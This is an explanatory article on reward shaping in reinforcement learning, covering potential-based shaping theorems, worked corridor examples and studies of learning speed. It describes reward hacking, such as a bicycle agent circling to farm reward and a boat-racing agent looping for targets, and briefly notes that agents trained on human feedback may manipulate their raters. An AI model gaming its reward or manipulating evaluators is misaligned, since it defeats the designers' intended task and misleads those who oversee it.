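# Is Traditional Reward Shaping Adequate for Robust and Efficient Reinforcement Learning?

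## What is reward shaping, and what does it mean to call it inadequate?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, using numerical scores for the results of its actions. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Reward shaping means adding extra scores along the way, usually written by hand, so that the program doesn't have to learn from final success or failure alone. The practice dates back at least to the mid-1990s, and researchers still disagree about it. Some treat it as ordinary engineering, while others see it as a source of faults and would rather have the program learn the reward from people's judgements.

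### A corridor with one reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) uses a task small enough to work out by hand. The task has five cells in a row. The first is a dead end and the last is the goal, and entering either one ends the run. The learning program, called the agent, starts in one of the three cells between them. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its two actions are a step toward the goal and a step away from it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step toward the goal". After each step, the reward function gives the agent a number, here 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else.

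The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 1 from the cell next to it, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the far one. These three numbers make up a value function, which gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Since no policy does better in this corridor, they are also V*, the value function of the best policy. At γ = 1 all three cells are worth 1, so a detour doesn't lower the return. At γ = 0 only the cell beside the goal has any value, so an agent elsewhere has no reason to prefer one direction.

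The agent starts out knowing none of these values and has to learn them from the rewards it receives, but almost every step in the corridor yields zero. Researchers call such a reward sparse. This is a minor problem in Murphy's corridor, where an agent that starts beside the dead end and steps at random still reaches the goal in one run out of four. With 99 cells between the two ends instead of three, it would reach the goal in only one run out of a hundred. The other 99 runs would all return zero, so the agent could not tell that getting 60 cells along was better than getting two. A robot arm that must pick up a block may never succeed by moving at random. Even when an agent does succeed, it still has to work out which of its many earlier steps contributed to the success.

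Reward shaping is a way to create a dense reward, one that gives feedback on most steps. The designer keeps the original reward r, adds a shaping term F, and trains the agent on r + F. The name comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides from Brown University, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. If the owner rewarded only the complete task, the dog might never earn a reward. Parr notes that an owner can happily keep adjusting a pet's rewards, but questions whether anyone should want to do the same for a robot.

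### How a hint can displace the task

Suppose the designer of the corridor gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.5 for every step toward the goal and no penalty for a step away. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from the far cell to the goal gets a return of about 2.17, including the shaping rewards. An agent that steps forward, then back, and repeats this forever gets 0.5 on every other step, for a return of about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

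A smaller hint can fix this at one value of γ but fail at a higher one. At 0.1 per forward step, walking straight earns 1.08 and shuttling earns 0.53. If the designer then raises γ to 0.99, a fairly common adjustment, the agent goes back to shuttling because it earns about 5.03, compared with 1.28 for walking straight.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this on a harder problem. Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding to a distant goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and was not penalized for the rest. Circles of a certain size are also a very stable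 way to ride a bicycle, so the agent could keep earning reward safely. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task.

The circling agent's behavior is now called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that fails the intended task. This definition distinguishes the reward on which the agent trains, often a proxy reward that only approximates what the designer wants, from the task metric, which is the designer's own measure of success. For the bicycle, the task metric is whether it reaches the goal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates the two in a set of small test environments, each of which has a performance function that the agent never sees.

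Another well-known example comes from OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, which describes an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the course, the agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies this as badly designed shaping, with the targets as the hint and the finish line as the task. That slightly overstates the case against shaping, because by OpenAI's account the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The designers had used the game's score as a stand-in for winning, so there was no correct reward for a hint to spoil. The example is good evidence that proxy rewards go wrong, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone adds hints to a reward that was already correct.

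The bonuses in the corridor and on the bicycle are both direct shaping, which means they add reward for some event and never subtract it later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes bonuses that repeat at every step as more dangerous, because an agent can gain reward by delaying the end of the task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, though it can still change which route the agent prefers.

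Potential-based shaping guides the agent forward without letting it gain reward by going back and forth. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a toy bicycle task. The task has four positions in a row, a reward of −1 for each ordinary move, a reward of 100 for arrival, and no discounting. If each forward move earns a direct bonus of 3, moving forward and back yields a net reward of 1, and repeating this enough times yields more than any reward for arriving. Klassen's alternative gives the positions scores, called potentials, of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so moving forward and back yields −2, the same as without shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*,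 proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, under conditions that need a separate section.

### The case against, and the reply

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out a case against shaping in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In many applications success is hard to define and measure, and even when a designer has a sparse signal of success, it may be hard to learn from. The designer therefore shapes the reward, but the shaped reward is often more exposed to spurious correlations, meaning behaviour that earns reward because it usually accompanies the true objective, though it has no value in itself. Pointing a bicycle toward the goal is an example. An agent that pursues such a reward hard enough ends up exploiting the difference between the reward and the true objective.

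Their preferred solution is to let people define the objective through feedback, commonly by judging which of two behaviours is better. Those judgements are used to train a reward model, a learned function that supplies the reward. They write that this "circumvents reward engineering challenges and fosters robust training", since the reward function can keep changing as the agent learns and meets new situations.

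Kaufmann and colleagues say that shaping "often" leads to spurious correlations, and the strength of their whole argument depends on how often. They also grant that researchers dispute how well human feedback solves the problem, because an agent may learn to manipulate the person who gives the feedback or exploit that person's errors of judgement. Their survey therefore argues for human feedback without showing that it avoids the original fault.

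Critics of reward shaping differ on what should replace it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that each added shaping term gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. This argument favors returning to a plain success signal. It is also a reason to be wary of reward models, since a neural network has many more degrees of freedom than a handful of bonuses.

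A milder criticism is that shaped rewards may steer an agent toward solutions their designers already had in mind and away from better ones. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for robots in space, acknowledges this about its own rewards, though it finds them effective for setting baselines. Each task's reward is a weighted sum of hand-written terms, with bonuses for subgoals such as approaching a target and penalties for jerky motion or wasted propellant.

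Papers on the other side usually treat shaping as a tool with known hazards. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, calls it a well-established technique for learning from less experience. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a dozen families of methods and says that in classical shaping, the extra signal speeds up learning while the original objective remains the standard of evaluation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends starting from the task, expressed in measurable terms, and using dense progress rewards when successful runs are rare, perhaps fading them out as the policy improves. It also recommends tracking success and each component of the reward separately, because the total return can look good while the robot fails.

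The bicycle controller in *CycleRL* (2026) is a recent example of this attitude. Its reward gives the agent a constant amount for every moment the bicycle stays up, plus more for holding the commanded speed and heading. The reward for staying up could, on its own, produce a bicycle that balances but goes nowhere, so the designers gave the speed and heading terms more weight to avoid a "stand-still" policy. A defender of shaping could fairly call this competent engineering, and a critic could just as fairly point out that the behaviour depends on a few hand-picked weights.

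The two camps share most of their premises. The robotics text warns that every reward term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can let an agent earn high returns without succeeding at its task, which is close to what Kaufmann and colleagues say. The camps disagree about whether a careful designer can catch such faults with reasonable effort, and whether the alternatives have fewer of them. The popularity of shaping does not settle either question. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) places shaping at the core of deep reinforcement learning for robots, but criticizes current practice for lacking systematic study.

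People use "reward shaping" in two senses, which makes the dispute harder to follow. In the strict sense, a shaping term is a hint added to guide learning toward a task that another reward already defines. Roboticists often use the word for everything in a hand-written reward, including penalties for energy use or violent motion. Many of those penalties reflect what the designer wants, so removing them would change the task.

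### What would count as adequate

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that the best policy under the shaped reward still performs the intended task. The circling bicycle is not robust in this sense, and more training would not have helped, because the reward function rewarded circling. Leike and colleagues would call this a specification problem and use "robustness" for other failures, so a critic and a defender of shaping can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is robust.

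It can also mean that results survive a change of reward weights, learning algorithm or settings. The corridor with a hint of 0.1 is sound at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. The stabilization study provides a less artificial example. In tasks such as bringing a mechanism to rest at a chosen position, designers usually penalise velocity as well as distance from the target. In the study's experiments, agents learned the tasks without the velocity terms, and larger velocity terms made training more sensitive to its settings and more likely to fail.

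Robustness can also mean that the trained policy keeps working when the environment changes, as when a walking robot moves from a laboratory floor to gravel. A policy can fail at this even if its reward function has no faults. Murphy gives the example of a video game that generates new levels at random, where an agent that has memorised one level is of little use in the next.

"Efficient" is ambiguous too. It usually refers to how few training steps an agent needs to perform well, which matters a great deal when each step adds wear to a real machine. It can also refer to how few hours an engineer spends writing reward terms, adjusting their weights and starting again after the agent finds a loophole. Preference feedback also takes human work, since somebody has to make the comparisons.

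Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration even though the best policy stays the same, so a reward can be robust in the first sense and still inefficient. A bonus that halves training time may do so by teaching an easier task. And a bicycle controller that reaches its goal in every simulated run may still fail in a crosswind if the simulation didn't include one.

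## When does shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Most claims that shaping is safe rely on Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on potential-based shaping, but people often cite it to support claims it doesn't cover.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. Besides states, actions, a reward function and a discount factor, such a process has a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. To shape the reward, the designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever action a takes the agent from state s to state s', the agent receives the original reward plus

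F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The same policies are then best under the original and shaped rewards. The designer may choose any potential, even a poor one, as long as its values are bounded and γ is below 1.

To see why, follow an agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each shaping term as the return does:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

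The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving. The gains and losses at later states cancel in the same way, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions don't affect the start state s₀, so shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the return of every path that begins there. A policy's expected return is an average over these paths, so it falls by Φ(s₀) too. If one policy beat another by 0.3 before shaping, it still beats it by 0.3 afterwards. Klassen points out that a policy slightly worse than the best one also stays worse by the same amount.

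Klassen's slides prove the result one decision at a time, which will be useful below. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. These action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

where E averages over the possible next states and max picks the best next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the average:

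Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s') + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose action values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

### A potential for the corridor

Cells 0, 1 and 2 are the three middle cells of the corridor, in order from the dead end toward the goal, and γ is still 0.9. If the designer uses the best policy's value function V* as the potential, these cells have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and both end cells have a potential of 0.

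| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 | −0.171 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 to dead end | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | −0.81 |

Under the direct bonus of 0.5, moving back and forth forever was worth more than finishing. With this potential, finishing is worth 0 and moving between cells 0 and 1 forever is worth −0.81. Finishing is better by 0.81, the same margin as with no shaping.

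Every correct step now earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward, so the agent can choose well by looking only at the next reward. Klassen recommends approximating V* for this reason. A designer who knew V* exactly would not need to train an agent, so the potentials used in practice are rough guesses, such as the negative distance to the goal.

Bahrpeyma warns that the cancellation does not quite mean that a loop earns no shaping reward, which is how people sometimes explain the theorem. If the cells have potentials of −3, −2 and −1, the negative of their distance from the goal, stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 earns 1.2 and stepping back earns −0.7, so one trip around the loop is worth 0.57 after discounting. An agent that repeats the loop forever collects 3 in total. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 3 from shaping, and gets another 0.81 for arriving. Under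 potential-based shaping, a loop can therefore earn shaping reward, as it did for the bicycle, but no more than the alternatives earn.

### What "necessary" means

The theorem has a converse. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, which is always harmless, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. If F does not have the potential-based form, then adding it changes the best policy for some combination of transition rule and original reward, but not necessarily for the task at hand.

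The smaller corridor bonus, 0.1 per forward step, does not have the potential-based form, yet at γ = 0.9 the agent's best policy is still to walk to the goal. That changes if the goal's reward is lowered from 1 to 0.1 and everything else stays the same. Finishing from cell 0 is then worth about 0.35, while stepping back and forth is worth about 0.53, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

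Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the dependence on the task comes from. He writes the search for a policy as a linear program, with variables for the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Shaping adds a weighted sum of these variables to the quantity being maximized. With a potential-based F, the variables cancel because visits into each state balance visits out of it, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting states. With any other F, whether they cancel depends on the transition probabilities. For example, a bonus with the same expected size for every action in every state would be harmless in an endless task, but the designer has to know the transition probabilities to check that the expected size is the same.

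*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task, and this set is wider than the potential-based one. A bonus outside the potential-based form, however, carries no general guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats its own machine-written rewards as having no such guarantee, since they lack the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation.

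### The potential as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction α of the way toward a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

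Suppose one such learner starts with every estimate at zero and receives the shaping reward, while another gets no shaping but starts each estimate for a state s at Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step. The proof is by induction, starting from the fact that neither table has changed at the beginning. If the changes have matched so far, the next updates must match too, because the shaped learner receives γΦ(s') − Φ(s) in its reward, while the other has γΦ(s') in its estimate for the next state and Φ(s) in the estimate it is correcting.

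In the corridor with the V* potential and α = 0.5, suppose both learners first step left from cell 1. The shaped learner's estimate for that action falls from 0 to −0.0855, and the other learner's falls from 0.9 to 0.8145. In both tables, the estimate for stepping left is now 0.0855 lower than the estimate for stepping right. The two learners will therefore behave alike under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for an occasional random move, or softmax.

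The equivalence helps explain the guarantee. Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and α shrinks at a suitable rate, so a potential cannot make the values permanently wrong. Wiewiora advised initialising the table with the potential instead of shaping. He thought shaping might still help when states are continuous and there is no table to initialise.

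It also shows how a safe potential can hinder learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting estimates are below the true values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. With optimistic estimates, the time is polynomial in environments without randomness. The distance potential above is pessimistic, because it puts cell 0 at −3 when its true value is 0.81. An agent that enters the dead end from cell 0 gets a shaping reward of 3, compared with 1.2 for stepping toward the goal. If it tries the dead end first and never explores afterwards, it will keep choosing the dead end, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

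### Runs that end

The proof requires the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) to vanish, which it does along an infinite path. But most training uses runs that end, and the term then stays in the return. Grześ gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 100, but the designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. If the agent starts one step from each goal, in a state with potential 0, its shaped return is 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent should prefer the first goal, even though it has no reward.

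Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because the agent then loses on its last step whatever shaping reward it has gained. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, which fails because states just before the goals can also have unequal potentials. In tasks without discounting, where every run must reach a goal, any constant potential shared by all the goals also works, which is why Klassen's toy bicycle task could give its single goal a potential of 9 without harm.

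Time limits also create end states, though less obviously. If the designer stops every run after 1,000 steps, whichever state the agent occupies at that moment is an end state for that run, and its potential must count as zero there. The same state can keep its usual potential in other runs. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) stresses that real training always imposes some limit, so a designer who applies the formula without this correction optimizes a different return from the one the theorem covers.

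The correction can hide progress in runs that stop before the goal. Suppose runs in the corridor start at cell 0 and stop after two steps, which is too soon to reach the goal. With the V* potential and a zero at the cut-off, an agent gets a return of −0.81 whether it advances to cell 2 or steps forward and back, so it learns nothing from comparing whole runs. Without the correction, the returns are 0 for advancing and −0.15 for stepping forward and back, so the agent can tell which run went better. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the potentials of end states unchanged, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

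When the time limit belongs to the training set-up and not to the task, the learner can instead treat the cut-off as an interruption and add its own estimate of the return that would have followed. In the shaped task, that estimate should already be lower by Φ(sₙ), so the leftover term cancels to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### Mismatched discounts and moving potentials

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) specifies that the γ in the shaping formula must equal the learner's γ. An engineer can break this rule by accident, either by changing the learner's discount factor without updating the shaping code or by writing the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). If the learner discounts and the shaping does not, the potentials no longer fully cancel, and at every step the agent earns an extra 1 − γ times the potential of the state it enters.

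In the corridor, cells 0, 1 and 2 have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and both ends have a potential of 0. When the shaping term and the agent both use a discount of 0.9, finishing from cell 0 is worth 0.81 and never finishing is worth 0. If the shaping term omits γ, finishing is worth 1.09, but walking to cell 2 and then moving between cells 2 and 1 forever is worth 1.47. The best policy under the shaped reward therefore never reaches the goal, even though the potentials are sensible and the original reward is correct.

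Potentials that change during training are less dangerous than they sound. Designers may want to revise a potential as they learn more, and some methods have the agent estimate it as it goes. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the agent uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t' are the arrival times. When the agent leaves a state, it still loses the number it gained on entering, so the sum is again −Φ(s₀, t₀).

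They tested this with potentials that were poor guides to the exit of a maze. A Q-learning agent had to cross the maze, whose shortest route takes 41 steps, and received −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the exit. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher far from the exit. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, all the agents learned the 41-step route, though the shaped ones took longer. The result contradicted a published opinion that the potential must converge before the agent can.

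A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a starting guess, because no initial table can include later revisions. Many modern learners, unlike the maze agent, also store past steps in memory and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma points out that if the software recalculates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the two no longer cancel and the proof fails. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the correct form, but the reward then changes with every revision, and the theorem doesn't establish how well the learner will handle those changes.

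### Turning advice into a potential

Potentials score states, but people often want to give advice about actions, such as "push the cart toward the side on which the pole is leaning". One approach is to let the potential depend on the action too, setting Φ(s, a) to 1 for the recommended action and 0 for all others. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can penalise an agent for following the advice. Without discounting, an agent that takes the recommended action and then a different one earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for the recommended action.

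Their own method takes advice written as an ordinary bonus R† and derives a potential from it. While learning the main task, the agent also learns a second value function Φ, using −R† as the reward. Once Φ is accurate, Φ(s, a) equals −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a) on average, so a shaping term in potential form reproduces the advice. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner, they rewarded moves to the right and down. Agents given this reward as a plain bonus got worse as training went on, because they found a loop that kept earning it. With the learned potential, agents found the goal sooner than unshaped agents did. The method also outperformed a plain bonus and two fixed potentials on a pole-balancing task.

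However, if the shaping term reproduces R† on average, the agent is effectively training on the original reward plus R†, and an arbitrary bonus can change the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought that the potential form prevented this. They calculated that shaping shifts each action's value by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), which is zero if Φ starts at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The shift at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s, a), and the initial potential is correct only for the first decision. This makes no difference when the potential depends on states alone, as in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, because every action in a state shifts equally. When the potential also depends on the action, the shift can reverse the ranking of actions.

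Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" who rewarded the agent for moving away from it. Agents using the 2015 method never settled on the best route, and more exploration didn't help. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the fault. Behboudian and colleagues then corrected the method by adding Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent chooses an action. The corrected agents found the best route despite the bad advice, but when the advice was good they learned more slowly than agents with no advice at all. The potential had usually changed since the agent received its shaping rewards, so the correction was too large and discouraged the moves the expert recommended.

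In their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns the task from the original reward and learns the advice separately. The advice influences its choice of actions with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. The guarantee holds because the agent is an ordinary unshaped learner once the weight reaches 0. The advised agent learned faster than an unadvised one in both the large grid and the pole-balancing task. However, someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls, and the experimenters chose knowing how good the advice was. In the small grid, the best setting spread the fall over 5 runs for the bad expert and 50 for the good one.

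Researchers have made similar corrections to curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and rarely have the potential-based form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives the agent the bonuses during a run and subtracts their total at the end, assuming that later actions do not affect earlier bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops that assumption and computes a correction at every step from the agent's own value estimates. According to Bahrpeyma, this kept the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, where the earlier corrections had failed to beat unshaped exploration. The guarantee now depends on the learner settling on a stable policy as well as on the reward.

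### Where the guarantee stops

We can use the theorem to identify the policies at which ideal training would end, but not to predict how long training takes, as the slower learners in the maze showed. We need other theory and experiments to determine whether good potentials speed up training enough to be worthwhile.

Potential-based shaping also cannot correct flaws in the original reward. If OpenAI had added potential-based hints about the finish line to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would have kept exactly the same advantage over finishing the race. The theorem does not apply to many robotics rewards, because the designer has written the whole reward by hand, with no separate success signal, so there is no original set of best policies to preserve.

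The theorem also compares policies by their exact expected returns, which a practical learner can only estimate. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential makes no difference, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which doing so measurably improved the results. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which uses a language model to supply the potential, argues that the guarantee still holds for learners that rely on their own value estimates, provided that they see the same shaped reward throughout. Common engineering choices, such as clipping rewards to a fixed range, can violate that condition. Clipping may cut off the large negative term that cancels the agent's earlier bonuses at the end of a run, so the agent keeps them.

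When several agents learn together, the guarantee is that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on a game with a reward of 10 for coordinating, −10 for trying and failing, and 5 for playing safe. Pairs trained without shaping learned to coordinate less than a tenth of the time. Pairs with random, constantly changing potentials did so more often, and no pair settled on the losing combination.

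## Does shaping make learning faster?

A hint can save training steps by giving the agent earlier feedback on whether an action was good, and by keeping it away from states that aren't worth visiting. Theory and experiments support both mechanisms, with measured gains from almost nothing to about fivefold. They also show that a correct hint can slow learning when it doesn't suit the algorithm.

### Sooner feedback

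In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) introduced the "reward horizon", the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. In the five-cell corridor, an agent in the far cell has a reward horizon of three, because no plan shorter than three steps earns more than any other. In a corridor with 99 cells between the ends, the horizon is 99. If the designer uses V* as the potential, every wrong step brings an immediate penalty, so the horizon is one.

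The reward horizon matters because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with it. With two actions, there are two one-step plans, eight three-step plans and about 6 × 10²⁹ 99-step plans. Laud and DeJong analysed a simple algorithm that tries every plan of the required length from each state it needs to learn about. They proved that its learning time is exponential in the reward horizon and depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states.

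*Is Traditional Reward Shaping Adequate for Robust and Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which took about 30 actions per run. The experiment used a shaping reward that had already worked well and varied only how often the agent received it. With shaping after every action, the agent took 1,400 runs to reach an average of 11 metres. It took 2,700 runs when it received the average shaping reward once every five actions, 4,500 when it received it once every fifteen, and 7,000 without shaping. Shaping therefore made learning up to five times as fast, and much of that gain depended on how often the agent received the reward. The slowdown was far from exponential, though, since making the interval fifteen times as long only about tripled the learning time.

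Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the ideal shaping reward as how much better the state after an action is than the state before it. This reward always gives a horizon of one, but like the V* potential, it requires the designer to know what each state is worth.

Littman (2022) also recommends a short horizon, as well as a large "action gap", which is the difference in value between the best action and the others. Potential-based shaping leaves these gaps unchanged, so it can help only with the horizon.

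Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, instead measure difficulty by a task's effective horizon. They imagine an agent that tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random actions, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. In a task with A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience, or T²Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

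The effective horizon is about as long as the whole run if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, but close to one if every correct action earns 1. It stays close to one even if those rewards all arrive together at the end, because random play after a correct first action still earns more on average than random play after a wrong one. By this measure, delay alone does little harm, which doesn't fit the walker's results very well. The measure does fit the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards, which random play almost never earns.

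Laidlaw and colleagues computed the effective horizon for 155 tasks without randomness from standard benchmarks. Its rank correlation with learning time was 0.81 for PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, and 0.74 for DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. They also made 77 versions of small grid tasks with potential-based shaping and tried to predict how much the shaping in each would change the learning time. They describe these predictions as accurate, but the correlations were only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

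Their results also suggest how much shaping changed learning speed. Because three older measures of difficulty do not depend on the reward function, they predict that shaping changes nothing. This prediction was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so the median effect of shaping, in either direction, was no larger than that. The effective horizon ranked the shaped tasks better than the older measures did, but its estimates of the change were less accurate, off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN.

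### Fewer states to search

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai et al., 2022) analyses the second mechanism. In its example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal is at one end. If the agent knows nothing about the goal, it has to explore both halves, but a good hint lets it ignore one.

The hint in the analysis is a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state. The guess can be wrong, but multiplying it by some constant β ≥ 1 must give an upper bound on the true value V*(s) in every state, so that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s).

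They gave this guess to a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that explores optimistically. UCBVI counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates where the actions lead, and plans as if rarely tried actions earned a bonus. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. The planned values start too high and fall with experience, so the agent tries any action that might be good and drops it once its estimated value is low enough.

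The standard bonus is scaled by the largest return any run could produce. Gupta and colleagues scaled it by Ṽ instead, so that the agent spends less effort on states that cannot have a high value. They also capped each state's planned value at βṼ(s).

The cap lets the agent stop exploring half of the maze. Suppose the best possible return from the middle is 10, and the guess for the first cell to the left, away from the goal, is 6. With β = 1.5, the agent can't expect more than 9 from going left. Because the algorithm is optimistic, the estimate for going right never falls below 10, so the agent stops going left after enough tries. It then never visits the states it could reach only by going left, even if the guesses for those states are poor. With β = 2, the cap would be 12, too high to rule out going left.

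Their main theorem limits the agent's regret, which is the total amount by which its returns fall short of the best policy's over T runs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the leading term is

H · βṼ_max · √(|S_remain| · |A| · T)

H is the number of steps in a run, Ṽ_max is the largest guess, |A| is the number of actions and |S_remain| is the number of states that the hint could not rule out. A second term grows with the logarithm of T, but it becomes large when the ruled-out actions are only slightly worse than the best ones. The standard bound for UCBVI has H² in place of H · βṼ_max, and the total number of states in place of |S_remain|.

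The leading term grows with the square root of the number of states, so removing half the states lowers it by only 29%. This still halves the number of runs needed to reach a given average regret. A good guess can give a larger reduction. In a task with 200 steps per run and a maximum return of 1, it replaces one factor of 200 with a number near 1.

The experiments used three small grid tasks. The guess for each state was its V* multiplied by a random factor. The agent with both changes generally had the lowest regret, and the cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus. The gain was largest in a corridor with the goal at one end and many useless states at the other, and smaller in a corridor where all exploration led toward the goal. Results were similar for β = 1.2 and β = 1.5, but very loose guesses slowed learning, especially when there were few routes to the goal.

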